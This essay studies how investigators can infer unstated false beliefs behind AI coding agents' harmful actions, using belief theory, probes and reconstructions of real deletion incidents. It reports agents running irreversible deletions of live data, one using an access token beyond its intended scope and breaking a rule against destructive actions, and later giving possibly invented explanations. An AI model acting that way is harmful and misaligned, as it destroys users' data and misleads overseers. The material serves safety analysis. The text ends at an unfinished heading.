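# Finding False Beliefs That an AI Agent Acts On but Never States

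## What a silent false belief is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or editing files. It can do harm because it has its facts wrong. Often the agent states the mistaken assumption in its reasoning or its report, where a reviewer can spot it. Sometimes the agent never writes the assumption down, and the record contains a harmful action with no visible reason behind it. An investigator then has to infer what the agent believed from what it did, how it answers questions, and the numbers the model computed while it worked.

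In an invented example that resembles things real agents have done, an engineer asks an agent to free disk space on a server before a test run. The agent lists the databases, finds a large one named orders-tmp, writes "Cleaning up" and deletes it. But orders-tmp is the production database. It got its temporary-looking name during a migration, and the company's shop has stored customers' orders in it ever since. The agent never writes that orders-tmp is a test copy, before or after the deletion. Still, the most likely explanation is that the agent believed it was one and would otherwise have left it alone.

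If that explanation is right, the agent acted on a silent false belief, which is a false latent belief that affects what the agent does but never appears in its text. A latent belief is something an investigator infers that the model takes to be true, based on the model's internal numbers or behaviour, whether or not the model says so. A stated belief is something the model claims in writing to believe.

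Each part of the definition needs its own evidence. To call the belief false, the investigator must know the actual state of the environment independently of the model. Here the server's configuration settles it. The belief shaped the action if the agent would have acted differently without it, which an investigator can't determine from a single run. Whether the agent left the belief unstated is easier to check, but some cases are borderline. "Cleaning up the test copy" states the belief, while "Cleaning up leftovers" only partly states it. A workable test is whether a careful reader could identify the mistaken assumption from the agent's words alone. The hardest part is showing that the agent had the belief at all.

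### Where a belief could be

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then transforms the result. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a likely one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with the text. The model's weights, which are the parameters set in training, normally stay the same from one run to the next.

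An agent is a model plus a program that detects when the model has written a command, runs the command, and adds the output to the text. The model then continues from there. Before acting, current models usually write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought. They compute later tokens partly from this reasoning, but it is not a direct record of their activations. Chalmers (2025) says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that chains of thought are often unfaithful, meaning they misdescribe the process that produced the answer, and probably very incomplete, leaving out beliefs and goals that matter. A silent false belief is a case of incompleteness, since every sentence in the agent's reasoning about orders-tmp could be accurate even if the decisive assumption is missing.

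Chalmers also separates active judgements, which a system makes at a given moment, from standing beliefs, which it holds even when they aren't active. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. In a neural network, he suggests, active judgements would be in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. At the moment of deletion, the agent might have judged that orders-tmp was a test copy. Or it might have a standing belief that databases with such names are disposable, which never became active in this run. A search of the activations could find the judgement but miss the standing belief.

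### Six situations that can end in the same deletion

Several different explanations could account for why the agent deleted orders-tmp with the words "Cleaning up". The table lists them, along with two similar cases in which the text is different.

| Situation | What the agent represents | What it writes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie | orders-tmp is the live database | "This is the test copy. Cleaning up." | Deletes it |
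| A false belief, stated | orders-tmp is a test copy | "This is the test copy. Cleaning up." | Deletes it |
| A silent false belief | orders-tmp is a test copy | "Cleaning up." | Deletes it |
| A true belief, left unstated | orders-tmp is the live database | "Cleaning up." | Moves the orders to another disk, then deletes it |
| A true belief that the action ignores | orders-tmp is the live database | "Cleaning up." | Deletes it, although it aims to keep the orders safe |
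| A habit | Nothing about whether orders-tmp is live | "Cleaning up." | Deletes it |

An agent that lies and an agent that states a false belief can write the same words and run the same commands. They differ only in what they internally represent as true, so a false sentence in a report doesn't by itself show that the agent was dishonest.

Any agent normally has true beliefs that it doesn't state. An agent that deletes a database assumes that the disk exists, that the command has its usual meaning and that the engineer wants the result today. Chalmers points out that the list has no natural end, since a system that believes one thing arguably also believes every "this or that" statement that follows from it. An unstated assumption is therefore not a sign of error. In the table, the agent's precaution reveals its true belief that orders-tmp is live. A worse agent might share that belief and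 still delete orders-tmp without a copy, because it cares more about disk space than about orders. The fault would then be in its values, since its belief is true.

An agent can hold a true belief and fail to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model steer through a grid of walls and doors. They describe three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway. An investigator who saw only the model walking into the wall would probably have guessed that it was mistaken about the layout.

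These cases need different fixes. An agent that mistook orders-tmp for a test copy needs better information, such as a clear label on the database. A label does little for an agent that already represents the database as live and deletes it anyway. An agent that deletes out of habit may never connect the label with the deletion.

### When there is nothing inside to read

Suppose the model practised thousands of clean-up tasks during training, all in disposable environments where deleting the large temporary-looking database was always right. Training adjusts the weights towards whatever earned success, and success never depended on whether a database was live. The model could then have learned to answer clean-up requests with deletions without learning to represent the difference between live and disposable databases. In production, deleting orders-tmp makes sense only if it is disposable.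 An observer can therefore say that the action presupposes this, but the model may not encode it anywhere.

The usual methods of detecting a belief may return an answer even when the agent has no belief on the matter. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations, produces an output for any activations it receives. The model has read the name orders-tmp, so its activations contain information about the name, and a probe could learn to classify temporary-looking names as test copies even if the model never makes that inference. Chalmers reports the general form of this objection, which is that correlations are easy to find and finding one does not guarantee that the system represents the fact in question. Questioning the agent has a similar weakness. Asking whether orders-tmp is live makes the agent consider the matter, perhaps for the first time,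 so if it answers "It's a test copy", the question may have produced the belief.

An agent's behaviour in other tasks can help distinguish a belief from a habit, because a belief affects what the agent does when pursuing many different goals. An agent that believes orders-tmp is a test copy can be expected to leave it out of the nightly backup too, and to tell a colleague not to bother encrypting it. A bare habit of deleting things on request has no such consequences. Many cases fall between a bare habit and a full belief. For example, an agent might delete databases with temporary-looking names and spare the others, be equally careless with the temporary-looking ones in three other kinds of task, and have no internal state that stands for "disposable". Whether it has a false belief about orders-tmp depends on what counts as a belief.

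### Two accounts of belief

Both accounts below can be used without settling whether language models have minds. Chalmers proposes setting that debate aside and using a thinner notion of belief, on which even a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees. The open disagreement is about what kind of evidence makes it correct to say that a system takes something to be true.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system on the basis of its behaviour. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett examined systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply a similar idea to language models. They define a system as having certain beliefs and desires exactly when one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them (quoted in Smolin and Wilder,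 *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026). Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make explicit that for an interpretationist the patterns in a system's overall behaviour are enough, so the belief needs no inner counterpart.

This simple version of the view counts too many things as believers. For example, we can predict what a thermometer will do by saying it believes the room is warm. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives Dennett's reply that a system has beliefs only if ascribing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The view also makes false beliefs hard to identify because, as Wilder notes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, any behaviour is rational given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. The agent that deleted orders-tmp may have cared about the orders but mistaken the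 database for a test copy, or it may have known the database was live and wanted the orders gone. We cannot tell which from one deletion. Wilder sees no way to avoid a normative standard, which here means asking what a reasonable agent would have believed with the same information.

That standard helps in a search for errors. The philosopher David Lewis held that an interpreter should ascribe even mistakes to a subject if the interpreter would have made them with the same evidence and training. The name orders-tmp would mislead many engineers, so it is much more credible that the name misled the agent than that the agent believed something false for no reason anyone can find in its context.

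An interpretationist identifies a false belief from a pattern in the agent's behavior. The agent leaves the orders-tmp database alone if someone renames it orders-live, or adds a note to the configuration file that the shop writes to it. If asked which of two databases to back up, the agent skips orders-tmp. The interpretationist can predict all of this from the single supposition that the agent wants to keep real orders safe and believes orders-tmp is a test copy.

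Smolin and Wilder have tested the statistical counterpart of that idea. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. It predicted them well for highly capable models and much less reliably for weak ones. This supports describing strong models as having beliefs, at least for one-off decisions. The experiment did not include long agent runs, which are a harder test because they involve hundreds of small choices.

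On representational accounts, a belief is an internal state of the model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) say that a model has a belief when it internally marks a claim as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses that mark to work out what to write. They give four conditions that such a state should meet, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires that what an investigator decodes from the state be mostly right on questions the model should get right. For the agent, these might be questions about databases whose status is obvious from their configuration. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition as a starting point, though it seems odd in a search for false beliefs. They compare it to learning an unknown language by starting with remarks about the rain rather than monetary policy. Once a decoding method has proved reliable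 on easy questions, a wrong reading on a hard one is some evidence that the model has a false belief, and not just that the decoding failed. They leave detecting systematically false beliefs as a later extension.

Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other. If the state marks "orders-tmp is a test copy" as true, it should mark "orders-tmp is the live database" as false, and rewording either sentence should not change its reading. Accuracy does not guarantee coherence. An earlier method scored over 80% on a set of common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, which shows that it had not been detecting truth.

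Uniformity means that one way of decoding beliefs works across subjects, such as databases, file permissions and the locations of cities. The authors call it a pragmatic requirement, since without it nobody would know where to look for the next belief, and they concede some weak evidence against it in current models. Finally, use means that the model draws on the state to produce its output. The direct way to check this is to alter the state and see how the output changes.

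On this account, finding the agent's false belief means finding a state that meets the four conditions in general. The state must also represent orders-tmp as a test copy just before the deletion, and changing it to "live" must stop the agent from deleting it. The state's accuracy is judged across many cases, because in the case under investigation the state has to be wrong.

Some writers use "internal belief" in a weaker sense. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) defines an internal belief in a game as the estimate of a hidden fact that a simple linear readout recovers from the model's activations. The paper states that this definition does not presuppose that the model uses the information, because it aims to measure whether the model does. The definition suits that purpose, but it would mislead in an account of an accident, where "the model believed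 the database was live" might mean only that an outsider could have recovered that estimate from the model's activations.

A state can also meet the four conditions without being a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the possibility that models merely accept claims, which means treating them as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe them. An engineer in a hurry may treat a database as a test copy while thinking it only fairly likely that it is one. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish the two, and they recommend varying the stakes and the evidence separately. If the agent starts checking once it is told that a mistake would lose a day's orders, though it has learned nothing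 new about orders-tmp, it was probably acting on acceptance rather than belief. In that case, requiring a check before every deletion would help more than a better label.

The two accounts agree on the plain version of the orders-tmp case. They disagree about an agent that is careless across many tasks but has no inner state behind the carelessness. An interpretationist may well attribute a false belief to that agent, while a representational account does not. Neither account attributes a false belief to an agent that merely has a habit of deleting what it is asked to clean up, because the habit predicts everything the supposed belief would. Attributing a true belief that the agent's action ignores requires some sign that the state affects other behavior, such as the agent's correct answers to questions, because a state that affected nothing would fail the condition of use.

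Which account an investigator can apply will often depend on access, since the companies behind the strongest models do not generally give outsiders the models' activations. Herrmann and Levinstein favoured examining internal representations partly because the models of 2024 showed so little behaviour beyond producing text, and did no long-term planning. That part of their argument has weakened, because an agent now leaves a long log of choices with real consequences. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, and an investigator who has both kinds of evidence has good reason to do the same.

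### The order of work

An investigator first establishes the ground truth, collects the exact text the agent had in its context, and looks for the step at which its actions first made sense only on a false assumption. The exact text matters because a model can hold a belief in one run that it doesn't hold in general. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and asked for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which stretch of reasoning the model had happened to write, so a fresh copy of the agent without the log may not make the same mistake.

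Reconstruction usually leaves several candidate beliefs. Asking the agent is the easiest way to narrow them down, but a question can lead the agent to state a belief it didn't hold when it acted. The investigator can next set up situations in which the candidate beliefs would lead to different actions, and see what the agent does. With access to the activations, the investigator can then look for the suspected belief just before the harmful command, when no question has yet prompted it.

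None of this shows that the belief drove the action. To test that, the investigator changes the suspected belief, by editing the text or altering the activations, and re-runs the agent many times from the same point (resampling). If the agent has demonstrably registered that the database is live but still deletes orders-tmp about as often, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Finally, the investigator validates the methods on agents deliberately given a known false belief and on agents without one. The second group is needed because a method that reports a false belief in every agent would appear to succeed in any single accident investigation.

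## Tracing an agent's failure back to an unstated assumption

Reconstruction works backwards from the harmful action. The investigator reads the log of the run and asks what the agent would have had to assume for that action to look like a reasonable next step. Anyone with a complete log can do this without access to the model's activations. But a log usually fits several assumptions, and it may also fit an explanation that involves no false belief.

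### The procedure

The investigator begins by sorting the log into three columns for what the agent saw, wrote and did. The first column covers the user's request, any standing rules, the files the agent opened and the output of its earlier commands. It must end at the harmful command, since nothing the agent learned afterwards can have influenced the decision to run it. The second column includes the agent's chain of thought and messages, as well as file names and comments in any code it produced, because an agent can state an assumption there. The third column lists each command exactly as it ran, with the actual value in place of every variable.

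In the invented example of the orders-tmp deletion, the first column holds only the engineer's request and a list of database names and sizes. The agent never opened the configuration file that connects the shop to orders-tmp.

The investigator then lists every condition that would make the action a sensible way of doing the task before choosing one. Deleting orders-tmp would be sensible if it were a test copy, if a fresh backup existed, or if the server kept deleted databases for thirty days. A clearer name would correct a mistaken belief that the database was a test copy, but not a mistaken belief that it had a backup.

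The next step is to check each candidate against the ground truth. If the server does keep deleted databases for thirty days, that assumption was correct and can't be the error. The ground truth includes how the tools behave, and the best way to learn that is to run the same command on a harmless copy. The log may also contain evidence against a candidate. If the agent had opened the configuration file ten steps earlier, the test-copy explanation holds only if the agent overlooked what it read. That can happen in a long run, but it makes the explanation less likely.

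Several other explanations compete with a false belief, and they leave different traces.

| Rival explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored an instruction | A rule in its context forbade the action, whatever the facts about the environment |
| A tool misbehaved | The command would have been harmless if the tool had worked as documented, or another program did the damage |
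| The request was ambiguous | A reasonable reader could take the user to have asked for what the agent did |
| The agent wrote the wrong command | The log contains a similar command or path that fits its plan better |

It is easy to blame an agent for damage that other software caused. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes a project in which scripts automatically saved every change to git, a program that keeps a project's history. Git had lost its index, the list of files it is about to save. When Claude edited a transcript, one script put that file into a new, otherwise empty index, and another script saved the result. Git compared the one-file index with the 876 files it had saved before and recorded 875 deletions. Claude had only edited the transcript, so we can explain the deletions without attributing to it any belief about the other files.

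A false belief and a rival explanation can both be true, since an agent can break a rule and have its facts wrong in the same step. The investigator should be able to say which assumption was false, which fact made it false, at which step the agent first relied on it, and whether the agent had written it down. The investigator can find most of this in a good log, but needs resampling to test whether the assumption caused the action.

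### 48,000 files behind folder links

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the post has since disappeared. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) says the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the original project alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

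*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent then found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script left the junctions in place but followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

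The decisive line in the log is the script's own total of 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributes 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the remaining 48,218 to the live project. Deleting the old mirror is a sensible part of rebuilding it, but the deletion relied on the false assumption that everything the script could reach from the mirror's folder belonged to the mirror.

The developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone, so the request was not ambiguous. The agent is also unlikely to have disregarded that instruction, since it was rebuilding the mirror so that it could work without touching the originals. After the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. This sudden alarm fits an agent that had expected a much smaller deletion, though an agent with no particular expectation might have reacted the same way.

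The agent's exact false belief is harder to identify. It may have taken the junctions for ordinary folders, which is how InternetUA describes the error. It may have known they were links but believed its code would not follow them. Or the model may have reproduced a familiar deletion routine without representing links at all, in which case it had no belief about junctions. The script would help distinguish these cases, since a faulty check for links would show that the agent knew links were a danger. Neither InternetUA nor Antipov reproduces the script or anything the agent wrote before running it, so their accounts leave open whether the agent had stated its assumption. Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

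### A live database used as a scratch database

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), Antipov describes how Claude Opus 5 emptied the database behind a personal website while reworking some of the site's pages. Two months earlier, a developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure. The command that emptied the database was `prisma migrate diff`, with the live database's address after the option `--shadow-database-url`.

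A shadow database is a scratch database that Prisma empties, then rebuilds in structure by replaying the project's saved list of past changes. The reset affected all 22 tables. Two of them, BlogPost and ApiKey, disappeared entirely because the saved list was out of date and did not include them. This supports Antipov's account of the mechanism, since replaying an old list would restore only the tables on it.

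The command would have been sensible if the address had belonged to a scratch database, or if Prisma only read from the database at that address. Antipov's article adopts the first explanation, that the agent confused the live database with a temporary one. The command fits both explanations equally well, but the circumstances slightly favour the second, that the agent misunderstood what the option did. The developer had connected the agent to this database for work on the site, so the agent had probably already been using the same address for the live data. Also, a command called "diff" usually compares two things without changing either. Many engineers could make the same mistake, which counts in favour of the second explanation by Lewis's standard for ascribing errors.

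The full log could probably distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent had earlier used that address to read or edit the site's content, it had good reason to know that the database was live, so a mistake about the option would be the better explanation. If it had set up a scratch database and later supplied the wrong address, it more likely confused the two databases or made a slip in writing the command. Labelling the live database more clearly would help with a mix-up. An agent that misunderstands the option needs a warning from Prisma, or permissions that don't let it erase live data. Antipov quotes the agent only from the moment it began to suspect damage, so we don't know whether it had stated either assumption before then.

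### Home folders mistaken for temporary ones

In August 2026, Opus 5 deleted a user's entire profile folder after being asked for a backup (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). The command that deleted it was `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, which removes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent seems to have been using a Unix-style command line on Windows, where `/c/Users/harih` refers to the same folder as `C:\Users\harih`.

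Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent expected a Windows-style path, took the Unix-style path for a different folder where it had put the backup by mistake, and deleted it. On this reading, the agent falsely assumed that two paths meant two folders. The explanation is attractive because it accounts for why an agent asked to make a backup would delete anything. The article quotes nothing the agent wrote before it ran the delete command.

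OpenAI found a similar confusion when it investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In the most common pattern, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026), the model tries to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path to the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. It then deletes the real home folder. Sottiaux calls this an honest mistake but does not explain how it happens.

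The new definition may not last. If the agent's software starts a fresh command line for every command, `$HOME` goes back to its old value, and an agent that deletes `$HOME` may believe it is deleting the temporary folder. Alternatively, the agent may have known which folder was which and written the wrong name. An investigator with several such logs can check whether the redefinition had lapsed in each of them. Sottiaux also says that the deletions mostly happened when the agent had full access to the computer, with no sandbox (a restricted area for its commands) and no automatic review. Those conditions explain why the mistake did so much damage, but not why the model made it.

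### PocketOS and the broken rule

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is Jer Crane's account of how his company, PocketOS, lost its database in April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix them by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It made the deletion with an access token taken from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions.

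The decisive line is a request to Railway that contains `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`. It deleted the volume's production data and also its backups, which Railway stores on the same volume.

Deleting the volume would have been tolerable if it had belonged only to staging and held nothing worth keeping. It would also have made some sense if Railway limited such a request to staging even when other environments used the same volume. The request includes the volume's identifier but no environment, so it doesn't show which environment the agent had in mind, or whether it had one in mind at all. Crane doesn't say where the agent found the identifier. The mistake would be understandable if the identifier came from a file of staging settings, but much less so if it came from a list that marked the volume as production.

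*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports the case as an agent ignoring a safeguard against destructive actions. However, the rule that the agent later quoted concerns destructive git commands, and deleting a volume is not a git command. If the rule did apply, it would have forbidden the agent to delete any volume without permission, even one used only for staging. Breaking the rule would therefore explain why the agent deleted a volume at all, but not why it chose one with customers' data on it. A false belief would explain that choice. Crane puts much of the blame on Railway for carrying out the request without asking for confirmation. A confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself would have prevented the loss whatever the agent believed.

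Crane quotes nothing that the agent wrote before the deletion. The only direct evidence of its assumption is its answer when he asked for an explanation, where it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". The agent plausibly held a false belief about the environment, but Crane's account does not show whether it stated that belief before acting.

### When nobody knows what the command did

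In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, to move the contents of his folder into a new one. The agent tried to create the new folder, ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, and then could not find the files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the attempt to create the folder had reportedly failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files. If so, the agent's assumption that the folder existed fails the check against ground truth.

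Gupta had analysed the `move` command's behaviour with an AI's help and wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works. In a Hacker News discussion of his post, which the site frontpage reproduces, commenters disputed the analysis. One wrote that Windows blocks the move and shows an error message if the destination folder is missing, and another that it creates the folder. Someone else pointed out that repeated overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and that the output showed none. Others suspected that the agent's own software had deleted the files, or that the agent had moved them successfully and then looked in the wrong place.

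If the agent looked in the wrong place, the folder did exist and the supposed false belief was true. Running the command on a few empty files, on the same version of Windows, would rule out several of these explanations. Without such a test, the case does not support the claim that an unstated false belief caused the loss. Even the failure to create the folder is uncertain, because the agent only guessed after the loss that the command to create it had "likely failed silently".

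### Why an apology is weak evidence

When a user asks an agent to explain a disaster, the agent's context already contains the harmful command, its consequences and often an angry message. From that text, a model can write a convincing account of its mistake whether or not it made the supposed assumption at the time. Within the same session, the model computes its answer partly from the activations of earlier tokens, which a human reader lacks and which may carry a trace of the original judgement. But the answer may not draw on that trace, and its wording does not show whether it did. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* gave readers a related caution that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

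The PocketOS explanation shows how the context can shape such an answer. The agent began by quoting a capitalised rule against guessing, then described its failure as a guess. It may have taken the word from the rule, or it may really have been guessing before the deletion, in which case it was acting on something less than a belief.

In the August case, the agent's entire explanation was "Sorry, typo." A typo would mean that it had intended to delete a different path. In Tom's Hardware's reconstruction, the agent deleted the path it intended to but was wrong about what was there. The log could help decide between these explanations, because a typo is plausible only if there was a similar path that the agent had some reason to delete. Other apologies give an investigator nothing to check. In November 2026 an agent deleted a law professor's lecture notes while renumbering pages and blamed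 "my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Carelessness might mean that the agent mistook the files for something else, or that it never considered what they were.

One of the Hacker News commenters describes a simple test of how readily models invent explanations. The user writes a false transcript showing the model taking actions it never took, then asks the model why it took them. Any reason it gives must be invented, and the commenter reports getting such reasons. This evidence is anecdotal, but an investigator can turn the idea into a proper control by giving the agent's real log to a different model, as if that model had written it, and asking for an explanation. If the other model gives much the same explanation as the agent did, the agent's explanation adds little to what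 the log already contains.

An agent's apology is still useful as a source of possible assumptions to check. Another commenter in the same discussion argues that a model can search a long log faster than a person can, and that some programs don't let the user see the full text the model received. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and Railway's records could show whether they did. An agent's report of damage is easier to check than its explanation. When Opus 5 wrote that it had destroyed the database, the developer could confirm this by looking, but had no similar way to check what the agent had believed ten minutes earlier. Questioning the agent before the harmful step avoids hindsight, although it has other problems.

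### Counting false assumptions

Incidents like these do not show how often false assumptions cause agents to fail. They became news because the losses were large or the apologies were funny. An agent that mistakes a database for a test copy but only reads from it may never prompt a complaint. Reporters also hear about deletions mostly from the people who lost the data, who may not have the full log or any reason to look for other explanations.

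One larger collection, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for companies that use AI, so it has a commercial interest in a high count. The collection may be a good place to find incidents, but each case would need its own reconstruction to determine whether the agent acted on a false belief.

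Even with honest counting, the cases would be hard to classify. The PocketOS incident could go under ignored instructions, as Mallett's report suggests, unsafe tools, as Crane argues, or false assumptions, according to the agent's own explanation. A count that allows only one cause per incident would discard two of these. A more useful study would start from complete logs of ordinary runs, including successful ones. At least two people would classify each failure separately, and they could choose more than one cause or answer "undetermined". The study would also record whether the agent wrote down the false assumption before acting on it.

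## Asking an agent what it takes to be true and checking the answers

Questioning an agent before it acts takes little effort and keeps hindsight out of its answers. In the orders-tmp example, someone can ask the agent to write down what it believes about the server before it deletes anything, then check those answers against the server. An investigator can do much the same afterwards by giving the agent a copy of the conversation that ends just before the harmful command and questioning it from there.

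### A record that software can check

The simplest arrangement is a form that the agent fills in as it works. For the clean-up task, the form might have fields for the name of the server, the database the shop writes to, the date of the last usable backup, and the databases the agent has permission to delete. The agent updates its entries after each command. Before any deletion, a short program looks up the same facts in the server's configuration. If the agent has entered "orders-main" as the shop's database and the configuration file lists "orders-tmp", the program stops the deletion. The program only compares the two names, so it doesn't need to interpret the agent's reasoning.

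An agent can fill in the form correctly and still act on something else in its context. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent's actions depend on what it records by splitting the agent into two models. The first reads each new observation and updates a list of short claims, each labeled on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". The second chooses the action from the goal, the list and the latest observation, without seeing the earlier history. A false claim on the list can therefore lead directly to a bad action. The second model may still act on assumptions from its training that aren't on the list.

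In text-based games, the labels became more accurate as the agent gathered evidence. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over a game. Lower is better, but the labels were still poor, since answering "50%" to everything scores 0.25 on the most common version. The models were small, with three and four billion parameters.

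The form also needs to cover more than one kind of mistake. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent keeps one record of its present situation, which is reset for each task, and another of how the environment responds to actions, which carries over between tasks. In the case of the emptied website database, mistaking the live database for a scratch one would be an error in the first record, which a program can check by looking up the right answer. Misunderstanding the Prisma option would be an error in the second, which takes a trial run to check.

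Forecasts can expose errors that no field on the form covers. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent writes down before each command whether it expects the command to finish without an error and what result it predicts for a particular test. Software then compares the forecast with what happened. These two predictions would not have helped with orders-tmp, since deleting a live database finishes without an error. The forecast has to include something the agent would get wrong because of its false assumption. With the 48,000 deleted files, the agent could have forecast how many files its script would delete, then run the script in a mode that only listed them. A forecast of about 7,000 against a list of 55,550 would have revealed the problem before any files were deleted.

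### Deciding when to check

Checking every entry before every action would take too long. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied which entries an agent should check when it can afford only a few. Their agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and kept a table of facts in three simulated worlds:

- ToolDAGWorld has software tools that depend on one another. The table records which tools the agent has loaded, which dependencies it has satisfied and which subgoals it has completed.
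- ObjectStateWorld has rooms and objects. The table records where the objects are, what is locked and what the agent is carrying.
- GraphNavWorld is a network of places whose connections change. The table records locations and connections.

The table starts out correct, but the worlds change during the run and entries go out of date. A check returns the true value of one entry and corrects the table, but it uses a step that the agent could have used for the task. The agent may use at most a quarter of its steps for checks, which was 7 out of 30 in the main experiments. Song and Cai compared seven policies.

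| Policy | When the agent checks |
|---|---|
| No-Probe | Never |
| Random-Probe | At random |
| Periodic-Probe | On a fixed schedule |
| Self-Uncertainty | When it reports low confidence in an entry |
| EnvProbe-Simple | When an entry's score reaches 1.5, starting with the highest |
| EnvProbe-Judge | As EnvProbe-Simple, but a second model call can overrule the decision |
| Oracle-Probe | When an entry is known to be wrong, which requires the true answers in advance |

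The score in EnvProbe-Simple is the sum of four numbers between 0 and 1. Two come from the task and measure how important the fact is and how directly the next planned action depends on it. The agent reports the other two, which measure how long the entry has gone unchecked and how unsure the agent is about it.

In ToolDAGWorld, 43.1% of the entries were correct at the end of a run with EnvProbe-Simple, compared with 31.3% under the fixed schedule. In the other two worlds combined, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. Dropping both of the agent's self-reports from the score raised accuracy in ToolDAGWorld to 49.1%, so the agent's self-reported uncertainty had been directing checks to the wrong places.

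The evidence that checking beats not checking is weaker. For the two worlds of places and objects, Song and Cai compare No-Probe with Self-Uncertainty and give accuracies of 35.2% and 38.7%. Both figures are higher than the 34.1% for EnvProbe-Simple, so No-Probe did better whichever figure is its own. In those worlds, using the score may therefore be better than a fixed schedule but no better than not checking at all. In ToolDAGWorld, where accuracy rose most, the count of checks that corrected an error is zero for EnvProbe-Simple. Song and Cai say that entries with no value yet distorted this count, but it leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement.

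### Why a better picture can mean fewer finished tasks

When Song and Cai removed only the agent's uncertainty from the score, the accuracy of the table in ToolDAGWorld rose from 43.1% to 48.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to excessive checking. The version without either self-report had about the same accuracy and completed 15.9% of tasks, which could easily differ from 20.5% by chance. Two agents with equally accurate tables can therefore complete quite different shares of their tasks.

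Checking leaves an agent fewer steps for its task. Suppose the task needs *K* useful actions, the agent has *H* steps and spends *P* of them on checks, and each remaining action is useful with probability *η*. The agent can then expect at most *η*(*H* − *P*) useful actions, so its chance of success is at most *η*(*H* − *P*)/*K*.

Tasks in ToolDAGWorld require a chain of nine changes. If 30% of actions are useful, 30 steps produce nine useful actions on average. If seven of those steps go to checks, the other 23 produce only 6.9 on average, so the chance of success is at most about 77%. The checks would have to raise the share of useful actions to 39% to bring the average back to nine. In the other two worlds, where tasks need only three to five changes, the version without self-reports had the highest accuracy and completed the most tasks.

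Completing fewer tasks matters less when a mistake can destroy data. An agent that finishes fewer clean-ups but never deletes a live database is usually better. Song and Cai score each task only as a success or a failure, so their completion rates don't measure how much damage a failure does.

### Changes the agent can see and changes it can't

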